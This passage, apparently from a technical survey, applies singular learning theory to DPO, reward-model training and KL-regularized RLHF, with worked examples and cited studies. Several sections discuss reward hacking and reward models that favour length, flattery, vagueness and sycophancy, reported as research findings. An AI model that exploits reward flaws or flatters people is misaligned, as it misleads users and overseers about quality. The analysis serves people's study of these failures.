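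| 4,500 | 42.1 | 45 | 19 to 1 for complex |
| 5,000 | 42.6 | 50 | 1,700 to 1 for complex |

The change is abrupt. With 4,000 samples most of the posterior is still on the simple solution, and with 5,000 almost none of it is. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) compares these jumps to phase transitions in physics. In a regular model, more data only narrows the posterior around one solution.

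The posterior can also stay on the simple solution after the complex one has become the better predictor. By the λ/n result, averaging over the complex region predicts better once 5/n is less than 0.01, which happens when n exceeds 500. Between 500 and about 4,170 samples, most of the posterior is in the region that predicts less well. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest prediction error.

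In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI alignment. They suppose that the complex solution is the behaviour the developers intended and the simple one is a shortcut that mostly fits the training data. A Bayesian learner with too few samples would then settle on the shortcut, even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. They acknowledge that the results concern Bayesian inference, while developers train networks by gradient descent.

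The figure of 4,170 is approximate because the calculation keeps only the two leading terms. If the neglected constants add 5 to the log-odds of the simple solution, the crossover moves to about 4,730. Random variation in the data also shifts the crossover. If the complex solution matches the truth exactly, a loss gap of 0.01 implies that the difference in fit has a standard deviation of about 0.14 per data point and about 9 over 4,170 points, which is enough to move the crossover by roughly 1,000 samples in either direction.

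The crossover also depends on the inverse temperature t, which multiplies the loss in a tempered posterior. The product tn replaces n, so at t = 0.1 the crossover comes at about 41,700 samples. For an ordinary likelihood, Bayes' rule sets t = 1. In a Gibbs posterior, where some other loss replaces the negative log-likelihood, the probability model does not fix t, so the analyst's choice of t partly determines the sample size at which the posterior moves.

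### The conditions

Watanabe and Lau and colleagues both list the technical conditions behind these formulas. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and mathematicians have relaxed some of them in particular cases. Any application to preference training has to consider seven:

1. **The loss is a negative log-likelihood or an admissible substitute.** Wang and Yang define λ from the excess of a general loss, so a Gibbs posterior can have a learning coefficient too. The loss must be an average over data points, and it must satisfy a version of condition 7, in which the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant multiple of its mean.

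2. **The data points are independent draws from one distribution.** If a dataset contains ten copies of every observation, n overstates the evidence tenfold, and the posterior moves to complex solutions too early. Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to independent draws from differing distributions, which they need for reinforcement learning.

3. **There is a prior on weights, and it is positive around the best ones.** The exact shape of the prior affects only the bounded remainder, but zeros matter. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for statisticians who want to avoid subjective assumptions, is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that it raises λ to at least d/2, which removes the advantage of a singular model.

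4. **The weight space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.** On the whole plane, the cross a²b² < ε has infinite area for every ε, so V(ε) has no exponent unless we confine the weights or use a prior that fades at large distances.

5. **The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights.** An analytic function equals its Taylor series near each point. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero, and it is so flat there that the volume below ε shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. Networks built from smooth functions usually meet this condition. ReLU networks, whose units have a kink at zero, need separate treatment, although Wang and Yang obtain bounds for them.

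6. **Some setting inside the weight space attains the minimum loss.** If the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, there is no w₀ from which to measure excess loss. For the LLC, w* must be a local minimum of the expected loss L, and trained weights may not be one. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that estimates can still be informative for language models, because they reflect a simplified version of the data distribution from which the faintest patterns are missing.

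7. **The truth is realizable, or the log-likelihood ratio has relatively finite variance.** Let f(z, w) = log( p(z | w₀) / p(z | w) ), the amount by which the best weights outperform w on one data point. Relatively finite variance means that the average of f² is at most a constant times the average of f. Both realizable truths and regular models guarantee it. It fails if two different distributions tie for best. Suppose a coin is fair, but the closest that a model can come is 40% or 60% heads. The two options have the same expected loss, yet after 10,000 tosses one typically fits better than the other by about 40 in log-likelihood, while log n is only 9.2. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020), the authors prove that the free energy then gains a term proportional to −√n, which outgrows λ · log n. Lau and colleagues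 say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for networks trained on real data.

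## Does the theory apply to DPO and reward-model training?

Singular learning theory can describe offline DPO, the standard version that trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, if we add a prior on weights and the preferences satisfy certain conditions. The theory then describes a posterior over weights, which developers don't compute. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects the solutions this posterior favours.

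Offline DPO meets two of the theory's conditions without modification. Its loss is a negative log-likelihood of the labels, so what the theory calls the "truth" is the share of people who prefer each response, rather than a distribution over good text. The log-likelihood is also analytic in the weights if the network uses smooth activation functions, because such a network never assigns a token zero probability.

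### A policy with two weights

Suppose each prompt has a numerical feature x, which can be positive or negative, and only two possible responses, A and B. The policy has two weights, a and b, and its log-odds of writing A rather than B exceed those of the reference policy by a·tanh(bx). The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is close to its input near zero. The DPO margin is β times this log-ratio, so

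P(A beats B | x) = σ( β · a · tanh(bx) )

If people are indifferent, each label is a fair coin toss and the best margin is zero for every x. A margin of m then has an excess loss of log cosh(m/2), which is about m²/8 when m is small. Averaging over prompts gives, near a = b = 0,

K(a, b) ≈ (β²/8) · a²b² · (average of x²)

The good weights form the same cross as for the network σ(ab), so λ = 1/2 and k = 2. Every point on the cross leaves the reference policy unchanged.

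Now suppose people's preference depends on x, with log-odds of 2·tanh(x) in favour of A, and β = 1. The best weights are (2, 1) and their mirror image (−2, −1), which define the same policy. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states that λ is half the number of weights when the best setting is unique and lies inside the weight space, the excess loss curves upwards in every direction there, and the prior is positive there. Each point meets these conditions within its own neighbourhood, so λ = 1.

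The upward curvature requires x to take at least two different nonzero magnitudes across the prompts. If x is always 1 or −1, the labels depend on a and b only through the product a·tanh(b), which is constant along a curve, so λ returns to 1/2. λ therefore depends on which prompts people see as well as on what they prefer.

With 10,000 labels, the complexity terms in the free energy are 9.2 when the preference depends on x (and x varies enough) and 2.4 when people are indifferent. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* covers larger networks of this family, which add several tanh units together. If people are indifferent and we add a second unit, the number of weights rises from two to four, but λ rises only from 1/2 to 2/3.

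### Rescaling the loss and changing β

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant c leaves λ unchanged. The weights with c·K(w) < ε are the weights with K(w) < ε/c, so their volume is proportional to (ε/c)^λ, apart from the logarithmic factor, and the exponent is still λ. In the free energy, n becomes cn, which adds λ · log c to the complexity term. The inverse temperature t in a tempered posterior has the same effect.

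The KL coefficient β is inside the logistic function, so changing it moves the minimum. With log-odds of 2·tanh(x), the best weights are (2, 1) at β = 1 and (20, 1) at β = 0.1. For large x, the policy multiplies the reference odds of A by about 7.4 at β = 1 and by about 500 million at β = 0.1. The learning coefficient is 1 in both cases in this example, because replacing a by βa is a smooth change of coordinates that turns one problem into the other.

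That convenience comes from having weights that describe only the change from the reference policy. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights produce the whole policy. Suppose the policy's own log-odds of A are a·tanh(bx), and the reference policy has a = 2 and b = 1. The best policy has the reference log-odds plus people's log-odds divided by β:

| People's log-odds for A | β | Best policy's log-odds for A | λ |
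|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | Any | 2·tanh(x) | 1 |
| −tanh(x) | 1 | tanh(x) | 1 |
| −tanh(x) | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have identical labels. At β = 0.5, the preference exactly cancels the reference policy's leaning, and the best weights form a cross. In the first row, λ is 1 even though people are indifferent, because the policy still has to reproduce the reference policy's behaviour. LLC estimates at different values of β are therefore taken at different minima, so they can differ even when the preferences are the same.

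### Choosing a prior on weights

DPO's derivation does not include a prior over the weights, so anyone applying the theory has to add one. Watanabe remarks in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) that the prior need not represent real prior knowledge of the weights.

A Gaussian centred on the reference policy's weights, where training starts, is a natural prior. It favours small changes to the weights and doesn't depend on the preference labels. Cutting it off at some large distance makes the weight space compact.

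The prior's contribution to the free energy stays bounded as n grows, but it can still be large. Moving each of a billion weights by 0.0005 standard deviations adds 125 to the free energy. With 170,000 labels, lowering the LLC by 10 reduces the free energy by only about 120. The solution the posterior favours can then depend on the width of the Gaussian prior, which the theory doesn't determine. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms can matter in their own setting when n is small.

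Lau and colleagues also use a Gaussian, but they center it on the trained weights to keep the sampler nearby while estimating the LLC. Because those weights were trained on the same data, this Gaussian is a computational device rather than a prior in the usual sense. They acknowledge that using the data twice has a drawback, but they saw no harm from it in their experiments.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty c·(a² + b²) to the average loss. After n labels the total penalty is n·c·(a² + b²), which corresponds to a Gaussian prior that narrows as n grows, whereas the theory assumes a fixed prior. If we treat the penalty as part of the loss instead, the excess loss for indifferent people becomes a²b² + c·(a² + b²), up to constants. This loss is bowl-shaped for any positive c, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1 and the singularity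 disappears. When c is far below 1/n, the penalty has little effect and the cross still determines how the posterior behaves.

### Unanimous preferences

When every label in a dataset agrees with the model's ordering, the DPO loss has no finite minimum. But the theory's condition concerns the expected loss over the population, so unanimous labels in a sample don't violate it. If one person in 1,000 prefers the other response, the best margin is log 999, about 6.9. Labels are unanimous across the population when a program checks the answers or a fixed rule picks the winner.

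A nearly unanimous population still causes problems at realistic sample sizes. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *LSC-DPO* that the loss becomes less sensitive to further changes as the margin grows. At a margin of 6.9, a label carries about 0.4% as much information about the margin as it does at zero, so the large-n formulas need many more labels to become accurate. The nearly flat loss at large margins may also make an LLC estimate low, even if the preference predictor is complicated.

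For completely unanimous preferences, the simplest fix is to bound the weights. Suppose everyone prefers A when x is positive and B when it is negative, and we restrict a and b to values between −5 and 5. The loss is then lowest at the corners (5, 5) and (−5, −5). It rises linearly as either weight moves inwards, so the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε², and λ = 2, twice the regular value. Watanabe requires a minimum in the interior, but these are on the boundary. They also move if we change the bound from 5 to 10, so the result reflects our choice of bound as much as the preferences.

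IPO's squared loss gives a finite best margin without a box constraint, but it isn't a likelihood, so the analyst has to choose an inverse temperature. Qu and colleagues instead adjust the loss's sensitivity during training. This improved their benchmark results, but a changing loss doesn't define a single posterior.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

Shi and colleagues note that the labels are realizable if they follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy network can represent π*. No network can realize cyclic preferences, because no reward function can make B beat A, C beat B and A beat C.

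Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three labellers, each with a strict ranking drawn from a broad family of random rankings. In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely.

This result is less damaging to the theory than it sounds. If all rankings are equally likely, half the population prefers each response in any pair, and a constant reward represents that exactly. The cycles come from taking majority votes of a small fixed panel. If every label comes from a new person drawn from the population, the true distribution is given by the population's preferences, which are realizable in this case.

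Labels from AI systems may be harder to fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' choices were consistent with a single noisy ranking. In such a ranking, if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The models violated this rule by more than sampling noise could explain, even with controls for prompt wording and option order. More labels from the same model would not remove the mismatch.

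One fix is to stop giving each response a single reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a vector and scores pairs with a function that changes sign when the two responses are swapped. For example, if three responses sit at equal angles around a circle and the log-odds are the sine of the angle between them, each response beats the next 70% of the time. The model still defines a likelihood for the labels, so the theory can apply to it. But the responses no longer have individual rewards, so the formula for π* and DPO's derivation from it can't be used. Liu and colleagues discuss Nash learning, which trains policies against each other to win such comparisons, but its solution is an equilibrium of a game rather than a maximum of the likelihood.

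One can also keep Bradley–Terry and rely on the weaker condition, relatively finite variance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) observes that under this condition all optimal weights give the same distribution, which here means the same label probabilities on the pairs in the data.

The logistic loss makes this condition easier to meet. Write m for the margins under weights w and m₀ for the best margins. Changing a margin changes the loss on any label by no more than the size of that change, so the squared difference in loss is at most (m − m₀)². If all margins stay between −5 and 5, the loss also curves upwards by at least 0.0066. If the available margin functions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also available, it follows that

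K(w) ≥ (0.0066/2) · average of (m − m₀)²

The average squared difference in loss is therefore at most about 300 times K(w), whatever people's true preferences are. A linear reward on fixed features satisfies the convexity assumption, but networks generally don't. For example, the average of tanh(x) and tanh(2x) is not of the form a·tanh(bx). *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that a misspecified preference objective may have several far-apart optima. If two of these optima are equally good but predict different labels, the free energy gains the extra term that Nagayasu and Watanabe found.

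Even when the condition holds, the optimum of a misspecified model depends on which pairs people compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the available reward function closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one weight θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ, which makes the best response less probable. At β = 10, the average reward falls from 1 under the reference policy to 0.968. Comparing mostly the first two responses would lower θ. The LLC describes the weights around the optimum that results from the mix of pairs.

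### Pairs from a changing policy

Independence can fail even with a fixed dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model: each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, an annotator who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer, so the second label adds no information. Treating each annotator's whole set of labels, or each complete ranking, as one data point avoids the double counting but reduces n and requires a joint likelihood.

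Online DPO creates a different problem. Its pairs come from the policy as it trains, so the distribution of pairs changes during training, and the expected loss L(w) depends on that distribution. Bayes' rule still works, because the probability of sampling a pair doesn't depend on the hypothetical weights w that the posterior evaluates.

If the policy converges, we can define λ using the pairs that the final policy generates. Elliott and colleagues' theorem for reinforcement learning allows samples to come from different distributions, but it assumes they are independent. In online DPO, each new pair depends on earlier labels. Collecting pairs in a few large rounds would bring practice closer to the theory, because the policy is fixed within each round. However, the pairs would become less relevant to the current policy between rounds.

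Convergence can also make the data uninformative. If the policy produces response A 99% of the time and B otherwise, only about 2% of sampled pairs compare A with B. Nearly all the rest compare A with itself, so 10,000 pairs contain about 200 useful labels.

### What changes for a reward model

A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same type of likelihood as DPO, so the remarks about priors, unanimity and cycles apply to it too. The regularization that keeps its rewards finite can again remove singularities.

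One difference is that a reward network can add any function of the prompt to its scores without changing its predictions, because it compares responses to the same prompt. A weight that affects only this function contributes nothing to λ, whereas a weight in a regular model contributes 1/2. Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing responses to different prompts to improve reward models. Those comparisons would depend on how the function differs between prompts, so the same network could then have a higher λ.

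A typical preference dataset also uses each response in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, which had 1.7 million votes on 130 models. Having so few labels per response doesn't violate the theory's conditions, because n counts labels and all the labels are used to fit the same weights. But estimating the reward of each response then depends on generalization across responses.

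Sun and colleagues prove that the prediction error of a suitable reward network goes to zero as the number of labels, n, grows. Their bound covers networks that approximate a smooth but otherwise unknown reward, and it weakens quickly as the number of input features increases. With 1,000 features and moderate smoothness, its main factor can shrink as slowly as n^(−0.002). Singular learning theory gives a much faster rate, λ/n, for predictions averaged over the posterior, but it assumes a fixed network that can represent the true preferences.

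### What the LLC measures for a preference loss

For DPO and reward models, the LLC measures the complexity of a preference predictor on the compared pairs. A low value means that a relatively large volume of nearby weights predicts the preference labels almost as well as the trained weights do. The LLC doesn't measure the complexity of the text that a policy writes.

The difference shows up if we add a third response C to the two-weight policy and never compare C with anything. A third weight c sets the probability of C to σ(c), and A and B share the rest in the same ratio as before, so the DPO loss doesn't depend on c. The policy produces C 0.7% of the time at c = −5 and 99.3% at c = 5. Both policies have the same loss, and if the preference between A and B depends on x, both have an LLC of 1.

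If we instead measured how well the policy predicts a set of written responses, the loss would depend on c. With generic probabilities for all three responses, the model would be regular and the LLC would be 3/2. An LLC for the preference loss can therefore stay constant while the policy's behaviour outside the compared pairs changes completely. Studying that behaviour requires a loss that depends on it, such as the divergence between two policies on sampled text.

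### Do reward models favour simple cues?

Policies trained with RLHF often write longer answers and more lists than people want. This is a form of reward hacking, where a policy scores highly by exploiting flaws in the reward. Elliott and colleagues use the free energy formula to suggest an explanation. A pattern such as "longer responses are better" may be simpler than a representation of genuine quality. If it achieves a comparable loss on the preference data, the posterior will give it more weight, and training a policy on the resulting reward will amplify the bias. Their experiments used an agent in a small gridworld, so they did not test this prediction on reward models.

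The meaning of "comparable" depends on the number of labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring longer responses reproduces 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena. A calibrated predictor with that accuracy would have an average loss of 0.683. Suppose a quality predictor is right 70% of the time, for a loss of 0.611. The posterior then favours the length rule only if the quality predictor's LLC is higher by more than 0.072 · n / log n. The last column shows the threshold if the two losses were much closer:

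| Labels n | Required gap in LLC, loss gap 0.072 | Required gap in LLC, loss gap 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 78 | 5 |
| 170,000 | 1,020 | 71 |

A network with billions of weights might have a gap of 1,000, so these figures don't rule out the suggestion. But they imply that reliance on length alone should weaken as developers collect more labels.

A reward model can also use length and quality together. With 170,000 labels, one additional regular weight for length adds about 6 to the free energy, so it is worth including if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.000035. If people choose longer answers slightly more often than quality predicts, any sensible statistical method would therefore use length. Evidence for a simplicity bias has to show that reward models rely on a cue more than their training labels justify.

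Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models and a panel of people then chose between the versions. The correlation between a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

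The training data explain part of the gap. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The reward models' preference for vagueness is harder to explain this way, because vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, yet the models preferred vague answers much more often than people did. The simple-cue account would predict this. But vague answers also tend to touch on more topics, so the models may have learned a reasonable preference for broad coverage and misapplied it.

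Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. In the free energy formula, the new pairs increase the loss of a predictor that relies on the cue. The improvement is consistent with the formula, but also with any other account in which reward models learn from their labels.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, penalized padding so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. "Shorter is better" is presumably about as simple as "longer is better", so simplicity can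 explain why a model relies on length, but the data seem to determine whether it prefers short or long answers.

Some of the biases they found don't look simple. Removing a few directions from the model's internal activations reduced the biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models were harder to reduce this way. If sycophancy is complex, its persistence would count against the simple-cue account. But this classification doesn't test the theory directly. The LLC depends on the volume of weights that predict the labels well, so a feature that occupies one direction in the activations need not have a low LLC.

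Length can also increase without a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the same growth when policies train against written checklists in which 90.2% of the weight is on things an answer should include. Longer answers satisfy more of those items, so the checklist rewards length. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard, style-controlled part of the benchmark RM-Bench. This indicates that they rely heavily on style, but doesn't explain why. A direct test of Elliott and colleagues' suggestion would be to train reward models on increasing numbers of labels, estimate their LLCs, and check whether the models shift from rewarding length to rewarding quality near the predicted sample size.

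## Does the theory apply to the reinforcement learning step?

Singular learning theory needs a posterior over the policy's weights, but the Bayesian account of RLHF gives one over responses. Elliott and colleagues built a posterior over weights for reinforcement learning and proved a free energy formula for it, but their theorem does not cover the KL penalty. The Bayesian identity partly fills this gap, since it makes the regret of a KL-penalized policy a KL divergence from π*.

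### Why the posterior over responses is not enough

The formula for the target policy π* contains π_ref, r and β, but no sample size n. The nearest substitute for n is 1/β, which multiplies the reward much as n multiplies the average loss in a posterior over weights. If we treat 1/β as n, then −log Z corresponds to the free energy, and we can check whether it contains a term like λ · log n.

It doesn't. As 1/β grows, the best responses dominate the sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If r_max is the highest reward, and p_best is the reference policy's total probability for the responses that earn it, then

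−log Z = −r_max/β − log p_best + a remainder that vanishes exponentially fast

The first term is linear in 1/β and the second is constant. In the three-response example, r_max = 2 and p_best = 0.1. The last column shows how a logarithmic term with λ = 1/2 would grow:

| 1/β | −log Z | −log Z + 2/β | ½ · log(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.68 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 10 | −17.70 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 100 | −197.70 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
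| 1,000 | −1,997.70 | 2.30 | 3.45 |

The logarithm is missing because λ measures how fast the near-optimal set shrinks as the tolerance decreases, and with finitely many responses that set stops shrinking. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best rewards, only the best responses remain. Their total probability is p_best however small the tolerance becomes, so the exponent λ is zero.

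An infinite set of responses can have a nonzero exponent. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 2⁻ᵏ to the k-th response, and that response's reward is 4⁻ᵏ below some upper limit. The probability of a shortfall below ε then shrinks roughly like √ε, so the exponent is 1/2. But this exponent depends only on the responses' probabilities and rewards, so it would be the same whichever network produced those probabilities.

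Z doesn't depend on the network being trained, so it cannot contain that network's learning coefficient, λ. Suppose π* gives responses A and B equal probability. A policy that computes the probability of A as σ(a) has λ = 1/2, and one that computes it as σ(a³) has λ = 1/6, yet both have the same target and the same Z. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a target distribution and approximating it. The formula for π* specifies the target, while the learning coefficient concerns how a network approximates it.

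### A posterior over the policy's weights

Elliott and colleagues start with a prior φ(w) on the weights and the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, which has no KL penalty. They define the regret as G(w) = R_max − R(w), where R(w) is the average reward of the policy π_w and R_max is the highest average reward that any weights attain. They want a posterior that favours weights with low regret.

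The theory is hard to apply to this step because a policy produces its own data. In supervised learning, we can score every setting of the weights on the same dataset, but in reinforcement learning, the average reward of sampled responses estimates only the average reward of the policy that generated them. Todorov's principle that probability is proportional to exp(−cost) therefore gives a likelihood only for the weights that generated the data.

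Elliott and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which reweights each response by how much more often the candidate policy would have written it. If yᵢ came from a policy with weights wᵢ, the estimated regret of any other weights w is

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [ π_w(yᵢ) / π_wᵢ(yᵢ) ] · ( R_max − r(yᵢ) )

Suppose ten responses from the reference policy in the three-response example contain seven As, two Bs and one C, and R_max = 2. The unweighted average shortfall is (7 · 2 + 2 · 1)/10 = 1.6, which is the regret of the reference policy. To evaluate the policy (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) with the same responses, we weight each A by 0.353/0.7 = 0.504 and each B by 0.274/0.2 = 1.371. The estimate is (7 · 0.504 · 2 + 2 · 1.371 · 1)/10 = 0.980, which is this policy's true regret. The estimate is exact because the sample has the same proportions as the reference policy. Estimates from other samples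 would be right only on average.

For agents that act in an environment, the environment's probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the estimate needs only the policies' action probabilities.

The Gibbs posterior over weights is then

p(w | Dₙ) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−t · n · Gₙ(w))

The coherence argument for general Bayesian updating supports this exponential form for the posterior, as it did for π*. Gradient descent on Gₙ is a version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, that learns from responses generated by other policies. So the algorithm and the posterior share an objective, but that doesn't show that the algorithm ends up where the posterior concentrates.

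Unlike π*, this posterior has a sample size, n. Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of sampled trajectories that training has used, which is the batch size times the number of steps. For Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, n would be 2 million.

The samples that this n counts add no evidence about human preferences, because all that evidence is already in the reward model, which can score any response. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power who knew π_ref and r could calculate π* without drawing any samples. The samples reduce only the uncertainty that comes from not having done that calculation.

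### The theorem and its conditions

For a small region U around a local minimum w₀ of the regret, Elliott and colleagues derive a free energy with the same form as Watanabe's:

Fₙ(U) = t · n · Gₙ(w₀) + λ · log n − (k − 1) · log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

Here λ and k describe the volume of low-regret weights, so the formula trades regret against complexity as Watanabe's trades loss against complexity.

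As with likelihoods, the weight space must be compact, the policy's probabilities must be analytic functions of the weights, and the data must be independent. The proof also assumes that the data-collecting policies converge to a policy that is not optimal. An optimal policy may never produce the worse trajectories, in which case calculating their importance weights would involve dividing by zero.

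A further condition, which replaces relatively finite variance, is that no trajectory a policy can reach earns more than the optimal return from its starting state. An optimal policy therefore earns exactly that return every time. The first version of the paper compared all trajectories with a single number, R_max. Elliott and colleagues credit Edmund Lau with finding an error in that formulation, and the third version corrects it.

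The correction matters for language models because the starting state is the prompt. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common prompts, and the best rewards are 2 for one and 0 for the other. R_max is then the average, 1, but an optimal policy never earns exactly 1 on either prompt. The original condition would therefore exclude nearly every realistic set of prompts. The corrected condition compares each response with the best response to the same prompt.

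Under this condition, the shortfall of a trajectory is never negative. If the importance weights are also bounded, each term in the estimated regret lies between 0 and some number M, so the average of its square is at most M times its average. The noise therefore shrinks to zero as the regret does, as relatively finite variance requires.

The condition can fail when the environment is unpredictable. For example, a sales agent might earn a reward of 1 or 0 for the same message, depending on the customer. If two different strategies have the same expected return, random variation in the rewards can favour one of them by more than λ · log n, as happens when two distributions tie for best. Elliott and colleagues leave this case open and suggest that Nagayasu and Watanabe's work on tied optima may help.

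This particular problem doesn't arise in text generation, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result, and a reward model normally gives the same text the same score. Elliott and colleagues prove that deterministic transitions like these satisfy their condition.

However, the proof relies on a policy that can follow a chosen trajectory with certainty, which language models cannot do. They compute a score for each token, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities that are all positive whenever the logits are finite. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the policy writes A with probability σ(a), where a lies between −5 and 5. The best setting is a = 5, with an average reward of 0.9933. Response A's reward of 1 is higher than this average, so the condition fails. If we remove the bound on a, no best setting exists.

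### Adding the KL penalty

The KL penalty creates a different mismatch with the theorem. The theorem assigns each trajectory a fixed cost, but the penalized reward r(y) − β · log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) changes with the weights, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover RLHF. Systems that omit the penalty, such as GLM-5, do have fixed costs, but finite logits then cannot reach the optimum.

The penalized costs can also be negative. The best attainable objective is β · log Z if the network can reproduce π*. Subtracting a response's penalized reward from this gives its shortfall:

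β · log( π_w(y) / π*(y) )

The shortfall is positive for responses that the policy generates too often and negative for those it generates too rarely. With β = 1 and a policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the shortfalls are −0.058, 0.195 and −0.112. Their average is 0.0087, which is the policy's regret. Although this average is never negative, individual shortfalls can be, so the argument that relies on terms between 0 and M no longer works.

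Applying the penalty token by token doesn't change the regret, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) makes this assumption for language models.

The penalty also removes an obstacle, because it makes the optimum attainable with finite logits. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, π* gives A log-odds of 1/β, so the best a is 1/β:

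| | Best a | Regret near the best a | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, a unbounded | None | | |
| No penalty, a between −5 and 5 | 5 | Linear | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 2 | Quadratic | 1/2 |
| β = 0.1 | 10 | Quadratic | 1/2 |

The weight space must be large enough to contain the optimum, and a bound of 5 would exclude the last optimum. The optimal policy now gives every response a positive probability, so the policies that collect data can also approach it without making the importance weights infinite.

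### Regret as a divergence from the target

The identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*) holds for every policy. If some weights reproduce π*, the regret is therefore

G(w) = β · KL(π_w‖π*)

The Bayesian result contributes π* to singular learning theory as the true distribution that the network has to learn, not as the posterior.

The match with ordinary statistical learning is not quite exact. If we drew texts from π* and fitted the network to them by maximum likelihood, the excess loss would be KL(π*‖π_w), with the distributions in the other order. The two divergences can be very different when the policy is far from π*, but they nearly agree when it is close. At β = 1 in the three-response example:

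| Policy (A, B, C) | KL(π‖π*) | KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 0.987 | Infinite |
| Reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.284 | 0.335 |
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.0087 | 0.0084 |

To see why they agree, let u be the ratio π_w(y)/π*(y). Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, we can write the divergences as averages under π* of two functions that are never negative:

KL(π_w‖π*) = average of (u · log u − u + 1)

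KL(π*‖π_w) = average of (u − 1 − log u)

Both functions are close to (u − 1)²/2 when u is near 1. If every response's probability is within a factor of two of its target, neither function exceeds the other by more than 26%, and the same bound holds for the divergences.

A constant factor doesn't change a learning coefficient. The set of weights with KL(π_w‖π\*) < ε contains all the weights with KL(π\*‖π_w) < ε/1.26, and the same holds with the two divergences swapped, so the volumes of the two sets shrink with the same λ and the same k. **At weights that reproduce π\*, KL-regularized reinforcement learning therefore has the same learning coefficient as learning π\* from samples by maximum likelihood.** The same argument works for many prompts if both losses give each prompt the same weight.

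The neighbourhood in which this holds need not be extremely small, even though a response's probability may be far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For a 24-token continuation, it's enough for each token's probability to stay within about 2.9% of its target, because the whole continuation's probability then stays within a factor of about 2 of its target (1.029²⁴ ≈ 2).

The argument assumes a finite set of responses, a realizable π* and a positive probability for every response. Finite rewards ensure that π* is positive wherever π_ref is, but other kinds of target may give some responses zero probability. Korbak and colleagues describe a target for a dialogue system that must never curse. It gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A network with finite logits gives the excluded texts some probability, so KL(π_w‖π*) is infinite for all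 weights. KL(π*‖π_w) is finite, but it might approach its minimum only as the logits grow without limit.

This equality follows from standard facts about KL divergence, but no published work appears to state it. Fan comes closest with a result about reward-weighted fine-tuning, a method that samples responses from the reference policy and minimizes

−exp(r(y)/β) · log π_w(y)

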